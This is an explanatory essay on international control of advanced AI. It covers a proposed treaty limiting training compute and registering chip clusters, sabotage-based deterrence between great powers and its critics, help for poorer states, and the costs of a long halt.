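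Every promise about powerful AI faces two further problems. First, power changes the stakes, so a fine that hurts today may be trivial to a company or state that AI has made far richer. Second, intentions change. A new chief executive or president may be less cautious than their predecessor, and the current one may become less cautious once dominance is within reach. Patell and Guest think regular diplomacy can help with the second problem because each meeting gives the other side fresh evidence of intentions, though words alone are weak evidence.

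An even stronger step would be what they call a foreclosure guarantee, which makes the forbidden act difficult or impossible. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests or run it only on chips that enforce limits. Developers cannot yet make refusals reliable, and anyone with the weights can easily undo some of the training. The chips might take several years to develop. A guarantee would also have to cover successor models, since a model that refuses to do something could help build one that would do it.

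A sceptical rival would have to verify that the AI systems it knows about are as limited as their owner says and that no others exist. Evaluators could test a declared system, though its owner would want to protect trade secrets. They would need to account for large amounts of computing across a whole country to rule out a hidden one. Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem at Tuwaitha in Iraq.

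## A proposed treaty on advanced AI and the states outside it

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would give inspectors the right to account for a whole country's computing power. No agreement in force gives them that right. The four of them work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. For the treaty, they define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

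The treaty's proponents see a halt as a weakest-link problem, so it has to reach every country, including those that never agree to it. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused and no one else did, they think the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The treaty would act earlier than a ban on release, at the training stage, since nobody can publish or steal a model that was never trained. It would do much less about models that already exist.

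### What the treaty would limit

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others and would decide everything by consensus. A technical body would run inspections and set detailed rules, subject to a veto by any Council member. The technical body's director could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

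The treaty limits training by the number of operations a developer uses:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it, and the developer may use only listed techniques |
| Over 10^24 | Banned, with some exemptions |
| Over 10^23, to retrain a model older than the treaty | Banned |

The model in the earlier example took 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train, which is twelve times the proposed limit. DeepSeek's V3 took about three times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and they describe their numbers as guesses.

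Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared building. This is far stricter than the American export rule of November 2026, which starts at about 760. Each country would have 120 days to find and register its clusters, and owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Large data centres could stay where they were, in private hands, but owners of small clusters might have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely. Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work to check what the chips were doing, and could require owners to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check. They would also monitor the factories that make AI chips.

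The figure of 16 comes from the time a cluster needs to break the training limit. Running at half its top speed on 8-bit numbers, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them would take

10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds

or two years. Larger clusters are faster but easier to find:

| H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | How hard the cluster is to find |
|---|---|---|
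| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Very difficult |

A cluster of 1,000 chips is the most awkward case, because inspectors might miss it and it could break the limit in under two weeks. As far as anyone knows, breaking the limit is still a long way from building superintelligence. The same cluster would need more than three years to reach 10^26 operations.

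Limits on chips would lose their effect within a few years if training kept getting more efficient. The treaty therefore also restricts research that would improve general-purpose training, spread it across unmonitored sites or produce better AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching the banned research. Officials would interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, which makes such monitoring conceivable. They admit that a few people exploring a new approach on ordinary computers might escape notice.

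People could keep using existing models, including ChatGPT. Companies could still develop AI for particular jobs, such as diagnosing disease or driving cars, and the technical body could let them exceed the training limit to do so. Agent software such as OpenClaw involves no training, so the limits on training operations would not affect it.

### Willing states, holdouts and hidden projects

A willing government with no AI inspectors could rely on the technical body, and on American and Chinese staff, to check its data centres. The Council's members would pay for that body. But the government would have to locate the chip clusters on its territory and set up an agency to police research, and no article of the treaty provides money for either task. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips from their owners or subsidise electricity for owners who cooperate, but only richer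 governments could easily afford this. In the smallpox campaign, WHO had to cover small local costs like these.

The treaty would normally require members not to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a state that refused to join. That state's companies could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though members could end those rentals too. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every state to join a coalition led by the two superpowers, partly because members could keep and buy chips.

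The treaty relies on force to stop a holdout that begins a dangerous project. Members would usually try sanctions first, then "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, air strikes. Members would promise not to retaliate against one another for such attacks, but a state outside the treaty would have made no such promise. The draft bases these attacks on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter. That right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would not accept that a training run is an armed attack.

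Members could leave on a year's notice, but they would first have to hand over or disable their large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

To find a secret programme, inspectors could compare sales records with declared chips, look for unexplained power use and interview the technicians who build data centres. Members would have to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. The treaty is weakest when the secret programme belongs to one of its two founders. Both must approve any short-notice inspection of a suspected site, so either could block one on its own soil. Either could also block a formal finding that it had broken the treaty. The other founder could then rely only on its own spies and the threat of acting alone.

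A small group with 16 or fewer H100s would face no routine inspection. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using models whose weights are already public, and a trillion-parameter model fits on eight H100s. The group could also retrain that model. Sixteen H100s would reach 10^23 operations, the limit for retraining older models, in about 73 days. The two-year figure applies only to training a model from scratch. The police might learn of the violation from an informant or a sting operation, but the group would have a good chance of finishing retraining before they did.

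If a dangerous model's weights were already public when the treaty took effect, the treaty would come too late to stop people from building agents with it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be much more invasive. In August 2025 they thought existing models did not clearly require this, but models have improved a great deal since.

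### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the great powers to restrain one another even without a treaty. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence threatens to sabotage the project. The sabotage might begin with cyberattacks and escalate to missile strikes on data centres. The threat is meant to stop the project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack.

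Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to several critics. One group, led by Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation, argues that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. For example, if superintelligence is worth 10 to a state, the project costs 2, and sabotage only destroys the project, the state should go ahead unless the chance of sabotage is above 80 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is still useful because a state that races has to spend heavily on protecting its data centres. If protection raised the cost of the project to 5, a chance of sabotage above 50 per cent would be enough to deter the state, provided the protection did not make sabotage much less likely to work.

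Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is another critic. He and Oscar Delaney doubt that either superpower could gain a decisive lead, because the United States and China are only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one if its AI systems took over AI research entirely. They consider this full automation of AI research a point at which rivals should intervene.

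Their scheme works only if rivals can notice the step, decide what to do and act before the project is finished. If that takes fifty days, they can stop a project that needs six months but not one that needs three weeks. David Abecassis, one of the treaty's four drafters, thinks the step from automated research to superintelligence could take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. Nobody has observed such a process, so there is little evidence for either estimate. The treaty depends less on which estimate is right, because its limits are meant to leave a long gap between the first violation and any real danger. Its procedures are still slow for a small, fast project. An accused country has five days to explain itself and another day to admit inspectors, by which time a cluster of 1,000 H100s would be halfway to the training limit.

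Sabotage is also open to the unilateralist's curse. Suppose nine states are able to attack a data centre, and each has a 5 per cent chance in a given year of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one attacks by mistake is

1 − 0.95^9 ≈ 37%

If three of the nine had to agree, the chance would be under 1 per cent. States share intelligence and can all make the same mistake, so the real improvement would be smaller.

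A later proposal would spread the power to intervene in roughly this way. An international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips at a few remote sites, where member states could monitor the AI systems. The votes of around 30 per cent of members would be enough to switch the chips off. The proposal assumes that direct monitoring would reveal a dangerous project almost at once, and that any project elsewhere would have too few chips to catch up. Any single state would also keep the right to bomb a site in an extreme case, as a check on the organisation, which brings back part of the 37 per cent problem.

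Countries without a leading AI industry have some leverage. Forethought, a research organisation, has suggested that middle powers could eventually demand off-switches on American data centres. Another plan would take effect without either superpower, once its members made up 20 per cent of the world's economy and 20 per cent of its population. The European Union and India alone would roughly meet both thresholds. Members would restrict trade with any state that pursued dangerous AI research outside the agreement, and hope that one superpower would eventually join and help to isolate the other. But a government that believed it was a year or two from superintelligence might accept the economic losses.

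### Help for governments that cannot yet oversee AI

In July 2024, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution calling for more help with AI for developing countries. China proposed it, and more than 140 countries sponsored it. In August 2025, the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue on AI governance, and scheduled the dialogue's first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can inspect a developer. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has proposed a voluntary fund of up to $3 billion for skills, data and computing. If the full amount were shared equally among 130 developing countries, each would receive about $23 million.

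Most of this work is meant to help countries use AI, and only a little of it would help them supervise developers. It could even make supervision harder, because inspectors would also have to monitor every large cluster of donated chips. This resembles the paradox Blomquist and colleagues described, in which sharing safety measures also spreads capabilities.

National AI safety institutes are nearer to what a treaty would need. Ten governments and blocs, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Singapore, launched a network of them in November 2024. Kenya was the only African founder, and China was not a founder. The members have jointly tested models and agents in several languages, which lets small institutes learn from larger ones. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,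 Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The American institute had removed the word from its name that June.

An institute that can test a model may be unable to find a hidden data centre, which takes customs officers, electricity records and police who know what an AI server looks like. Resolution 1540 gave states a way to ask for similar help with nuclear materials, but the draft treaty has no equivalent.

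### Limits that others set

Poorer states would have little say over the treaty. The Council could amend it without their votes, though they could make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. The limits would also preserve an existing inequality, because American and Chinese companies could keep using models they had already trained with more than 10^24 operations, while a newcomer could never train one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar exception for five nuclear states, and its other members have complained about it ever since.

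Scher and colleagues offer these states continued access to chips and existing AI services, and some protection from a catastrophe they could not prevent alone. A country with no large AI developer would give up less in the short run than the United States. But the Council could limit the world's production of AI chips to what is needed to replace existing chips and allow modest growth. If the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, as IFP estimates, this cap would leave most of the chips in the United States.

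The plan for a shared organisation goes further. It would give members a share of computing based on their population and needs, and let them all use the technologies its AI systems developed. If shares depended on population alone, India would get about 18 per cent of the world's AI computing and the United States about 4 per cent. American leaders are very unlikely to accept that, so any real offer would probably fall far short of it.

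### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for the proposed treaty, but they think leaders would act if they understood the danger. In the version of the paper published in 2026, they cite a statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. They also propose building up to the treaty in stages. Governments would start with joint declarations and direct lines between officials, then exchange information about large training runs, and only later agree to binding limits. The dialogue on AI that the United States and China announced in 2026 looks like the start of the first stage.

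Reaching the treaty in stages takes time, however, and Scher and colleagues warn that delay will make verification harder as chips spread and governments build secret facilities. They are probably right on both points, so the politically realistic route to the treaty may also make it less effective.

An authoritarian leader could abuse the new powers the treaty would give governments to watch researchers, restrict publication and control computing. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They would limit abuse by defining the powers narrowly, sharing control among several countries and making the system transparent. Their argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is fairly close. If it is fifty years away, people would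 live under the restrictions for decades before they were needed. Two governments would also hold most of the power in the treaty, and they could agree to relax its limits for their own projects.

A long halt would also forgo any benefits of more capable AI, for example in medicine. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction intolerable. With about eight billion people alive, that chance amounts to an expected loss of 800 million lives. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, a twenty-year delay would leave 12 million deaths unprevented, far fewer than 800 million. If it could prevent half of them, the delay would leave 600 million unprevented, and a halt that removed only half of the extinction risk, saving an expected 400 million lives, would no longer be worthwhile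 by this measure. The calculation leaves out future generations, who would count heavily in favour of caution.

Some critics think a short pause would be enough because AI systems could soon do much of the safety research themselves. Scher and colleagues answer that a system able to solve the safety problem might already be too dangerous to trust with it. They grant that a pause of about five years could reduce the risk substantially, and would leave the length to world leaders. A shorter treaty would mean far fewer lost benefits and might be easier to sign, but it would still need nearly all of the same inspections.
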